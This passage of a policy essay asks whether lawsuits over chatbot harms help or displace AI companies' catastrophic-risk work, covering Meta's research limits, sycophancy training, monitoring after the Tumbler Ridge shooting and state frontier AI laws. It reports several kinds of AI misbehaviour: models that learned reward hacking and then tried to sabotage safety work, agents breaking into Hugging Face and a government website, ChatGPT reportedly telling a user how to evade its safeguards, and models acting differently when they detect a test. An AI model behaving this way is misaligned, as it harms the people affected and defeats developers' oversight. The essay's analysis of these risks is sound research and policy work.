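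Cayce Savage, who led research on children's safety in virtual reality, gave a similar account in *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025). She said that a lawyer decided what she could study and that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing. As a result, she couldn't tell the senators what share of children had been harmed. She also said the restrictions tightened so quickly that a year later she probably couldn't have published her reports from early 2022.

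Meta denied the allegations. Its spokeswoman, Dani Lever, said they rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that the company had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, replied that this was not truthful. Meta's answer doesn't rule out her account, because Meta could have stopped particular studies without a blanket ban.

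Judges have seen some of the lawyers' advice. Such advice is normally confidential, but not when a client uses a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Judge Yvonne Williams of the District of Columbia's Superior Court found probable cause to apply this exception to Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* quotes her finding that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" parts of their research, specifically to reduce the company's potential liability. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

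Other judges have been more cautious. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California decided that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about research on young users. In July the District's appeals court let Judge Williams's ruling stand, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable error" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Case Updates*, 2026). That is a much weaker endorsement than agreeing with her.

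Haugen's disclosures probably triggered the restrictions, since the states did not sue Meta until October 2023. But the researchers said Meta was trying to avoid legal liability, according to The Hill's *Meta back in the hot seat*, and Judge Williams found the same motive in the lawyers' advice. Meta also had commercial reasons to avoid some research. Sattizahn said Meta's leaders opened a virtual reality app to people on phones and computers without any safety research because they wanted more users to engage with it.

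Outside pressure improved some protections too. Savage said that educating parents became a priority for Instagram only after Haugen spoke out, and that Meta built parental supervision for its headsets only in response to regulators. By her account, the company did nothing for eight years and then demanded those features in less than a year, too little time to do the work properly. If she is right, Meta responded to scrutiny by building protections that the public could see and by limiting the research that might have shown whether they worked.

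### How the cases against Meta ended

Internal documents were central to the cases. According to The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026), lawyers for the states told the court in August 2026 that Meta had hidden its research on addiction. They cited one document that said young users "are the best ones" and another that described teenagers as "hooked".

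Meta had already lost twice that year. A New Mexico jury found against it in March, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

On 26 August, in the second week of the states' trial, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta must pay the larger group at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It owes the remaining $5 billion only if other large social media companies adopt comparable protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to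 $17.1 billion*. The settlement, which has taken effect, also limits how teenagers can use the apps and requires Meta to do more to check users' ages.

Meta's settlement with the states did not resolve thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, as EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) noted. In October, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

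If Meta did restrict research to protect itself, it still paid a great deal, and we can't tell whether it would have paid more if its researchers had been free to document the harm. The research Meta did do allowed Brian Schwalb, the District's attorney general, to make an accusation he couldn't otherwise have made. When he announced the settlement, he said that Meta's "own internal research confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", according to News From The States.

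### How discovery can reward ignorance

In discovery, each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents that the other side requests. Plaintiffs may therefore obtain a company's internal study of a danger and use it to win the case or to persuade a jury to add punitive damages.

Suppose a company expects its product to injure 1,000 people, all of whom will sue. If it has never studied the danger, each claim costs it $200,000 on average, because many plaintiffs can't prove that it knew. If it has a study describing the danger, each claim costs $1 million. The study might also show engineers how to prevent injuries, but it would save the company money only if it prevented more than 800 of them. A company that expected to prevent fewer would save money by not studying the danger.

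Liability for failing to test, by contrast, gives companies a reason to do research. Suppose courts treat the lack of a study as carelessness, so that each claim costs $900,000 even when the company knew nothing. The study then saves money if it prevents more than 100 injuries. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of the study, but they show that discovery doesn't always discourage research. Its effect depends on how severely courts treat ignorance and whether the company intends to act on what it finds.

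American courts recognise a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court ruled that manufacturers must have the knowledge of an expert and test their products. The families suing OpenAI allege that it tested too little before release. But such claims are harder to prove than those based on a damning memo, because the plaintiffs must show what a study nobody carried out would have found.

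Companies' lawyers know how useful documents can be to plaintiffs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which supported Meta's appeal in the District, cites a guide for in-house lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some advice of this kind is harmless, such as telling researchers not to write that a product kills people if the data show only a weak correlation. Advice is dangerous when it stops people from collecting the data or warning their colleagues.

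The settlement with the states partly addresses this problem. An independent auditor will monitor Meta's compliance, and a new foundation will study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. Meta's lawyers will find it harder to block research that Meta doesn't run, though outside researchers may know less than Meta's staff about how the apps work.

### Could the same incentive reach research on catastrophic risk?

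An AI company's lawyers could restrict its catastrophic-risk research even if the suits concerned only chatbot users. Sattizahn said that Meta locked down internal discussion groups after Haugen's disclosures, which made it very hard for teams to share safety data. At OpenAI, a single department long handled both consumer protection and tests for dangerous capabilities, so a rule written for one kind of work could easily apply to the other. The states' suits against OpenAI also include claims about autonomous agents and the company's pledge to fund safety research, and the states' lawyers may ask for internal documents on both.

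Sattizahn gave one example that went beyond ordinary consumer harm. He said Meta staff had investigated the use of the company's camera glasses in the New Orleans terrorist attack on New Year's Day 2025, but that internal restrictions kept them from telling the teams that design such products. He left Meta in 2024, so he must have learned this from others, and he didn't say whether fear of lawsuits was the reason for the restrictions.

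The incentive should be weaker for the largest disasters. A company that couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic anyway has little more to lose if investigators find a memo that predicted it. Much catastrophic-risk research is also about what future models might do, and nobody can sue over that yet.

Incidents of moderate size are more worrying. When AI agents break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim may be able to sue, and the developer can afford to pay any damages in full. Its lawyers may then want engineers to write as little as possible about what went wrong, but a frank account of such an incident is among the best available evidence on loss of control. Texas City's 2005 safety plan described a related problem, in which staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences". They feared blame from managers, however, rather than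 lawsuits.

So far, OpenAI's public record differs from the one Meta's researchers described. Even after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many users were in distress, the sort of figure Savage said she could not collect. It also published its warning about Astra's cyber capabilities. Both publications gave plaintiffs useful material. But Meta's alleged restrictions became widely known only after researchers left and courts obtained documents. If lawyers at an AI company were already discouraging studies of catastrophic risk, the public might not find out for years.

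### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests or treatment mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Its cost is hard to measure because patients can sue almost every American doctor, which leaves few for comparison. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber describe an exception in the military health system.

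Active-duty service members could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their spouses and children could, even if they saw the same doctors. In a civilian hospital, every patient could sue. Simply comparing service members with their families would be misleading, because the two groups differ in age, health and the care they need.

Frakes and Gruber therefore used the closure of hospitals on military bases, which pushed both groups towards civilian hospitals. Families could sue both before and after the move, but service members could sue only after it. If spending rose by 7% for families and 12% for service members, the 7% would reflect the other differences between military and civilian hospitals. The remaining 5 percentage points would be the estimated effect of liability.

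They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. They could have missed a small benefit to patients from the threat of lawsuits, since serious medical errors are fairly rare.

Of the three cases, this one provides the best evidence that liability causes defensive work, because the closures give a reasonable picture of what doctors would have done without liability. It is weaker evidence of displacement, because Frakes and Gruber measured extra spending on patients who could sue but did not test whether other patients received less care as a result. A hospital can often order another scan without cancelling anything, whereas an AI company with a fixed number of engineers must take them off other work to do more defensive work.

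We also can't infer from the 5% figure how much defensive work AI companies do. It compares ordinary liability with none, while AI companies face a rapid increase in suits under rules that courts are still working out. Doctors also make separate decisions for each patient, whereas an AI company can change how its chatbot replies to everyone at once, so a defensive measure such as an automatic crisis-line message may cost very little to run. Age checks and human review cost more, and if they protect the company better than they protect its users, building them takes engineers away from work on both consumer harms and catastrophic risks.

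## Which consumer protections also reduce misuse or loss of control?

Some consumer protections correct weaknesses that also matter for misuse or loss of control, while others serve only children and people in distress. Training a model not to flatter its users could in principle help with all of these risks, though experiments have given mixed results. Systems that flag dangerous conversations for human review already deal with both self-harm and violence. Age checks, parental controls and alerts to relatives do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

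### How training on approval can reward flattery

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score usually combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Suppose a user plans to quit a job to sell an unworkable invention. A frank reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, so training favours flattery even though nobody has asked for it.

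Something similar happened to GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, and the model began to endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

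OpenAI's standard test results had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' feedback. At the time, the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and false answers mainly to track progress.

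After the episode, OpenAI promised to treat deception, false answers, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. This is an example of transfer, since a failure that affected ordinary users led to a stricter rule on deception, a central concern in work on loss of control. The suits against OpenAI did not cause this change, because the company made the promise on 2 May 2025, almost four months before the Raines sued.

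User approval is also only part of the explanation for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three sets of sycophancy tests to compare three small models before and after training on people's preferences. Before this training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% as high as they were afterwards. The training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

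Those results are consistent with OpenAI's account of one bad update to a much more widely used model, but they suggest that a developer can't remove sycophancy just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings. It would also have to change the example replies used earlier in training and perhaps the text the model first learned from, which takes more work and affects everything else the model learns.

### The link with more serious misbehaviour

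Reward hacking happens when a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the known tests but doesn't work on anything else. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats sycophancy as another form of it, because agreeing with people can earn a high score whether or not the answer is true.

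Reward hacking, in which models exploit flaws in their rewards, matters for loss of control because it may lead to other misbehaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to reward hack and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including attempting to sabotage safety work. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that broader misbehaviour rose when models started reward hacking and did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

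The same paper found much less broad misbehaviour when the training prompts had presented reward hacking as acceptable. How far the misbehaviour spreads therefore seems to depend partly on how training frames the cheating. Neither result shows that a chatbot that flatters its users will sabotage its developers. Researchers have to change one of these problems and measure the effect on the other to find out whether they share a remedy.

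### Do the remedies carry over?

The most encouraging evidence comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI, who wrote conversations to test fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible steps. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded good behaviour in them. A second model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The first model did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and related behaviour, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

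A narrower version of the experiment, in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations, bears more directly on the lawsuits. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning from 59.5% to 66.3%. A measure of general misalignment improved by 3.7 points, which could be due to chance.

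The benefit depended on what the researchers rewarded. When they used the same mixed set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. A company that merely trains its chatbot on more conversations about mental health might therefore see no improvement in other areas.

Transfer also occurred in the opposite direction, as a model trained on the traits without any health or science conversations still improved on tests of health and mental health. A company might therefore be able to protect distressed users partly through general alignment work, and so would have less reason to move researchers away from it.

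Several things limit what we can conclude. The health conversations were not a response to the lawsuits, and OpenAI may have trained on similar material anyway. Models can recognise tests and behave better in them, although this model also improved on 14 of 16 tests drawn from real use, by a smaller average of 3.6 points. It also became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests instead of 1.5%. Across OpenAI's released models, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11, so a good result on sycophancy is weak evidence of how a model will do on other tests, such as those for deception.

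Reducing sycophancy on its own has been less successful. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) trained three models on flattering replies. While training some versions, they also activated an internal feature associated with sycophancy, so that the model would have less need to learn the behaviour. They then switched the feature off and tested the models on 400 prompts that invited flattery and 296 harmful requests.

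In the largest model, this method cut sycophancy by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same replies, but it raised refusals of harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest, it cut sycophancy by 43 points but also reduced refusals by 7.1 points. So a model can become less sycophantic without getting better at refusing harmful requests.

The method helped more when the harmful requests came with emotional pressure, such as praise or disappointment. Ordinary training on flattering replies had reduced refusals under pressure by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points in the three models, from smallest to largest. Selected versions trained with the new method refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than the flattery-trained models. This is useful evidence about misuse, since people who want dangerous help may well plead for it. But Wang and colleagues mostly repaired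 damage that their own flattery training had caused, so the results don't show that a commercial model would gain as much.

A remedy for one fault can make another worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute tested seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, for instance by giving the same answer to differently worded questions. They applied these methods to 108 models with deliberately induced faults. The two methods that worked best against reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method, and more often increased. A team working on loss of control could therefore undo some of a consumer team's progress unless both teams test the finished model.

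One reason for these mixed results may be that the faults are partly separate inside the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites studies that found independent internal patterns for sycophancy and truthfulness, and for agreeing with users and praising them. Engineers could then weaken one pattern without changing the others.

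Sycophancy may also distort the tests that researchers use to study loss of control. Some models behave better when they seem to be under observation, which many researchers take as a sign of hidden aims. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the models may instead be doing what they think researchers want. When the team trained four models to be more sycophantic, three became significantly better at detecting signs of a test. Other measures of misbehaviour rose by less than 5 points. The team acknowledges that hidden aims remain a possible explanation. If the sycophancy explanation is right, reducing sycophancy would make some catastrophic-risk tests easier to interpret, even if it did little to make the models safer.

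Rewarding honesty and care in many situations seems to carry over better than suppressing flattery alone. The lawsuits could encourage either. The families list heightened sycophancy as a defect, and a company could respond by training its chatbot to disagree more often. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes a proposal for training models to give the same honest answer whether or not the user pressures them. The proposal adds cases in which the user is right, because otherwise the model may learn to contradict people automatically. That would hardly make a chatbot safer for someone in distress, and it wouldn't make it more honest.

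### From a flagged conversation to a decision

Monitoring is more directly connected with misuse. Suppose a ChatGPT user writes about attacking a workplace. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, should flag the conversation. A trained reviewer then considers it alongside the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's past behaviour, and can dismiss the case, decide that the user has broken the rules, or send it for closer examination.

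For a serious enough offence, OpenAI aims to close the user's account immediately, close their other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI says it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others.

A self-harm case goes through the same detection and human review as a violence case, but reviewers may then alert a parent or a trusted contact. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It can refer weapons cases to the police, as it can violence cases, since its rules also prohibit terrorism and weapons development. The company can therefore use the same secure review software, staff training and procedures for contacting the authorities in several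 kinds of case.

The judgement in the middle is harder to share. A psychologist can help decide whether someone means to carry out a threat, but may not know whether a question about chemistry is dangerous. Weapons cases are also much rarer, so a company can't simply add them to a self-harm classifier and expect it to work. If 80 of 800 million weekly users were planning a biological attack, and software flagged all of them and one in every thousand of the others, reviewers would face about 10,000 false alarms for every real case. At OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal planning, equally accurate software would produce fewer false alarms than real cases.

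### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account.

OpenAI and the people suing it agree on much of what followed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that a human reviewed the account after the automated flag and that the company closed it in June 2025. OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the case did not meet its threshold, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found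 this account only after the authorities released her name.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI's investigators concluded and who decided not to alert the police. Thirty people who were at the school sued in September. According to OPB, they allege that the investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, or someone under him overruled their advice to alert the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators report to Kwon himself. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI did not identify "credible and imminent planning", but some staff could still have wanted to call the police.

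Outsiders still can't check most of this. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has filed its own suit in California over the failure to warn. The province's privacy commissioner also ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the shooting, but the company is contesting the order, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

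Even in OpenAI's version of events, detection worked but the later steps did not prevent the attack. Closing the shooter's account did not keep the shooter off ChatGPT, and the threshold for telling the police was too high to cover this case, which OpenAI says it would now refer. ChatGPT may also have failed. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) describes an American journalist's finding that the chatbot had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards.

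These failures would matter at least as much if the user were planning a chemical attack. OpenAI has since made its referral criteria more flexible, so a case can qualify even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time. It also promised to get better at recognising banned users, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically review the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. A person planning a larger attack may be just as vague about the details and as willing to open a second account.

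Here a consumer-harm case has probably improved protection against misuse, but the lawsuits are only part of the reason. OpenAI said it had begun revising its criteria several months before February 2026, possibly after the Raine suit. It made its further promises two days after meeting Canadian ministers, and the first families of Tumbler Ridge victims sued two months later. The shooting and the government's response are enough to explain those promises, though the suits may now give OpenAI a reason to keep them.

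### Tests over long conversations

OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT may give a suicidal user a hotline number at first and a harmful answer many messages later. The same weakness could help someone who gradually builds up to a dangerous request. Testing whole conversations can reveal both problems.

OpenAI's safety summaries, the notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, helped with violence as well as with suicide and self-harm, the harm at the centre of most of the families' suits. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI again left out the starting rates.

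Extending the notes to cover misuse involving weapons or cyberattacks would require further work, which OpenAI has described only as a possibility. In more than 4,000 checks, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error about suicide risk might make a chatbot needlessly gentle with a user who isn't suicidal, while an error in a biology case might make it turn away a legitimate researcher for as long as the note lasted. OpenAI would also need biologists to decide which individually harmless questions are dangerous in combination, because the psychiatrists who helped design the notes can't do that.

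Long tests matter for loss of control too, because an AI agent may take hundreds of steps before it does something its developers didn't want. OpenAI saw this with an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had not caught. The company suspended access, wrote new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. Engineers testing for loss of control can also check a whole sequence instead of one reply, and can perhaps reuse some of the testing software. They still need new test cases, because test conversations about suicide don't examine an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs.

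### Protections for children and families

Age prediction, parental controls and trusted contacts do much less to reduce misuse or loss of control. Age prediction moves under-18s to what OpenAI (2025) calls a more protected version of ChatGPT. That version doesn't restrict an adult who wants to build a weapon, and it doesn't affect what an AI agent does inside the company.

Parental controls might occasionally help a parent notice that a child is planning violence, but the Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18 by the time of the attack. Trusted-contact alerts cover only self-harm, and few people planning an attack would name someone to be warned about it.

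Some parts of these systems might be useful elsewhere. The identity check that lets adults remove the limits set for teenagers could help a company restrict its riskiest biology or cybersecurity features to people it has vetted. The reviewers who aim to assess self-harm alerts within an hour could also gain experience that helps in other emergencies. But a company concerned mainly with misuse would build identity checks for the few people who need those features, rather than estimate the ages of hundreds of millions of users.

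If lawsuits displace catastrophic-risk work, the loss would be greatest where effort shifts to measures like parental controls. An engineer who moves from weapons classifiers to parental controls produces little that the old team can use, while one who moves to monitoring for violence may produce a good deal.

### Catastrophic-risk work without a consumer counterpart

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for a skilled and determined person. A chatbot can treat every distressed user well and still fail such a test. Good behaviour and dangerous knowledge can even increase together. In the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the model trained on beneficial traits also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

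Developers also have to protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A thief could run the model without the developer's monitoring, reviewers, account bans or any other consumer protection built around it. No family has sued over stolen weights, and better responses to users in crisis don't make weights harder to steal. General security work overlaps a little, because the staff who protect users' private conversations have some of the skills needed to protect weights.

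Oversight of agents inside the company also has little to do with the suits over suicide and delusion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running an internal evaluation, and no consumer was involved. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced afterwards, like its system for users, passes suspicious cases on for closer inspection, but it looks for unauthorised actions by an agent rather than signs of danger in what a person writes. Reviewing users' conversations would not have taught OpenAI's staff which commands on a research computer were suspicious.

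### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgements about how much each measure could reduce a risk if it worked as intended.

| Measure | User harm | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | High: flattery can reinforce delusions and reckless plans | Low to moderate: it helped models refuse under emotional pressure, but not reliably otherwise | Uncertain: sycophancy resembles reward hacking, but a remedy for one can worsen the other |
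| Rewarding honesty and caution in many situations | Moderate to high: it improved scores on mental health tests | Moderate: it made a model harder to steer towards harmful replies | Moderate: it reduced cheating and deception in tests |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | High: they find users in danger | High: they find users planning violence or seeking weapons | Low: they watch users, though similar designs can watch agents |
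| Human review and referral | High: reviewers can alert a parent or trusted contact | High: reviewers can close accounts and call the police | Low: reviewers judge people's intentions and not a model's actions |
| Tests over long conversations | High: safeguards can weaken after many messages | Moderate: they can reveal a plan spread over many requests, but weapons need separate expertise | Low to moderate: agents also need long tests, but of actions |
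| Age prediction and parental controls | Moderate: they limit what minors see, but can misjudge ages or depend on linked accounts | Low: they place few limits on adults | None: they don't affect how agents behave |
| Trusted contacts | Moderate: they can bring help, but only to users who opt in | Low: the alerts concern self-harm | None: they don't affect how agents behave |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Low: they don't measure how a model treats its users | High: they show which models need stronger safeguards | Moderate to high: they can show whether a model could carry out a cyberattack by itself |
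| Protection of model weights | Low: few users' injuries involve stolen models | High: a thief could run the model without any monitoring | Moderate: it also makes it harder for an agent to copy a model out of the company |
| Oversight of internal agents | Low: these agents don't talk to consumers | Low to moderate: it may catch an employee who misuses an agent | High: it can detect and stop unauthorised actions |

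## Does consumer-protection work prepare firms for catastrophic-risk laws?

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk. A company that has defended itself against consumer suits already has people who log incidents, decide which ones to escalate and answer officials' questions. Their experience should help with the administrative duties in these laws, but much less with the technical duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or assessing models that only the company's own staff use. Even administrative skills may not spread through a company automatically. When an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company took almost three months to tell the government.

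### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 is similar enough that the three laws amount to a de facto national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

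The companies that meet the thresholds only partly overlap with those that families have sued. OpenAI and Google are in both groups, but Character.AI is probably too small to be a large frontier developer, so its lawyers' experience in court probably won't be used to comply with the rules for those developers.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

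- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The RAISE Act repeats this definition almost word for word. A hundred suicides after separate conversations with a chatbot would not meet it, because they would not be a single incident. All three laws also exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

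California and New York require companies to report the same four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury. The fourth can occur without harming anyone. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

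| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the company learns of it |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
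| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

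The California fine comes from a summary by BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. The Illinois deadlines and fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments. These fines are small for the companies involved. OpenAI's reported revenue of about $40 billion a year amounts to $1 million every 13 minutes.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. Neither California nor New York sets the thresholds. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which leaves less room for generalities.

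Before releasing a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the same quarterly duty in Illinois.

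SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise such concerns internally. An employee who reports only that a chatbot is harming teenagers would have to rely on other laws for protection.

### What a sued company already has

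| Legal duty | What consumer suits may have left in place | What the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Written safety rules; lawyers who check public claims | Capability thresholds, tests for them, and security for model weights |
| Report critical safety incidents | Incident logs, escalation rules, contacts with police | Logs of what agents do, and a test for when one is out of control |
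| Summarise risks from internal use | Regular reports to executives or the board | Assessments of models that no customer has used |
| Keep unredacted documents for five years | Systems for preserving evidence | A decision about which test records to keep |
| Let employees report dangers | Complaint hotlines | An anonymous channel to people who understand catastrophic risk |
| Undergo an audit (Illinois) | Outside experts; staff who answer requests for documents | Independent auditors who can judge dangerous capabilities |

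Consumer-protection work and catastrophic-risk laws probably overlap most in incident reporting. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts when a company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the company must know in advance who can make that judgement outside working hours. The rotas and contact lists it uses for self-harm alerts could also be used for these reports.

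Rules on preserving evidence also help firms prepare. A company that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant documents, and SB 53 requires developers who redact a published document to keep the full version for five years. The same lawyers and storage can serve both purposes. But a legal order to keep users' conversations doesn't help engineers decide which records of an agent's test runs matter, and a large developer may have billions of these records.

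The outside experts a firm hires for consumer-protection work are less useful for complying with catastrophic-risk laws. Clinicians can't judge dangerous capabilities. In Illinois, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, so a company also can't use its paid advisers as auditors.

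The lawsuits did little to bring about safety frameworks. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily. A developer that can meet the law's framework requirement today can do so mainly because it worked on catastrophic risk before any family sued it.

Consumer-protection work prepares firms least for rules on models they use only internally, because customers can't use those models or complain about them. A company could therefore have an excellent crisis-response team and still have nothing to report about them in its quarterly summary.

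Some legislators have nonetheless thought consumer-protection and catastrophic-risk work could share a system. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4705*, as introduced, would have required developers and large chatbot providers to publish a "public safety and child protection plan", and would have created one state mechanism for reporting both kinds of incidents. SB 315, by contrast, deals only with catastrophic risk.

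### A failed alert and an agent's break-in

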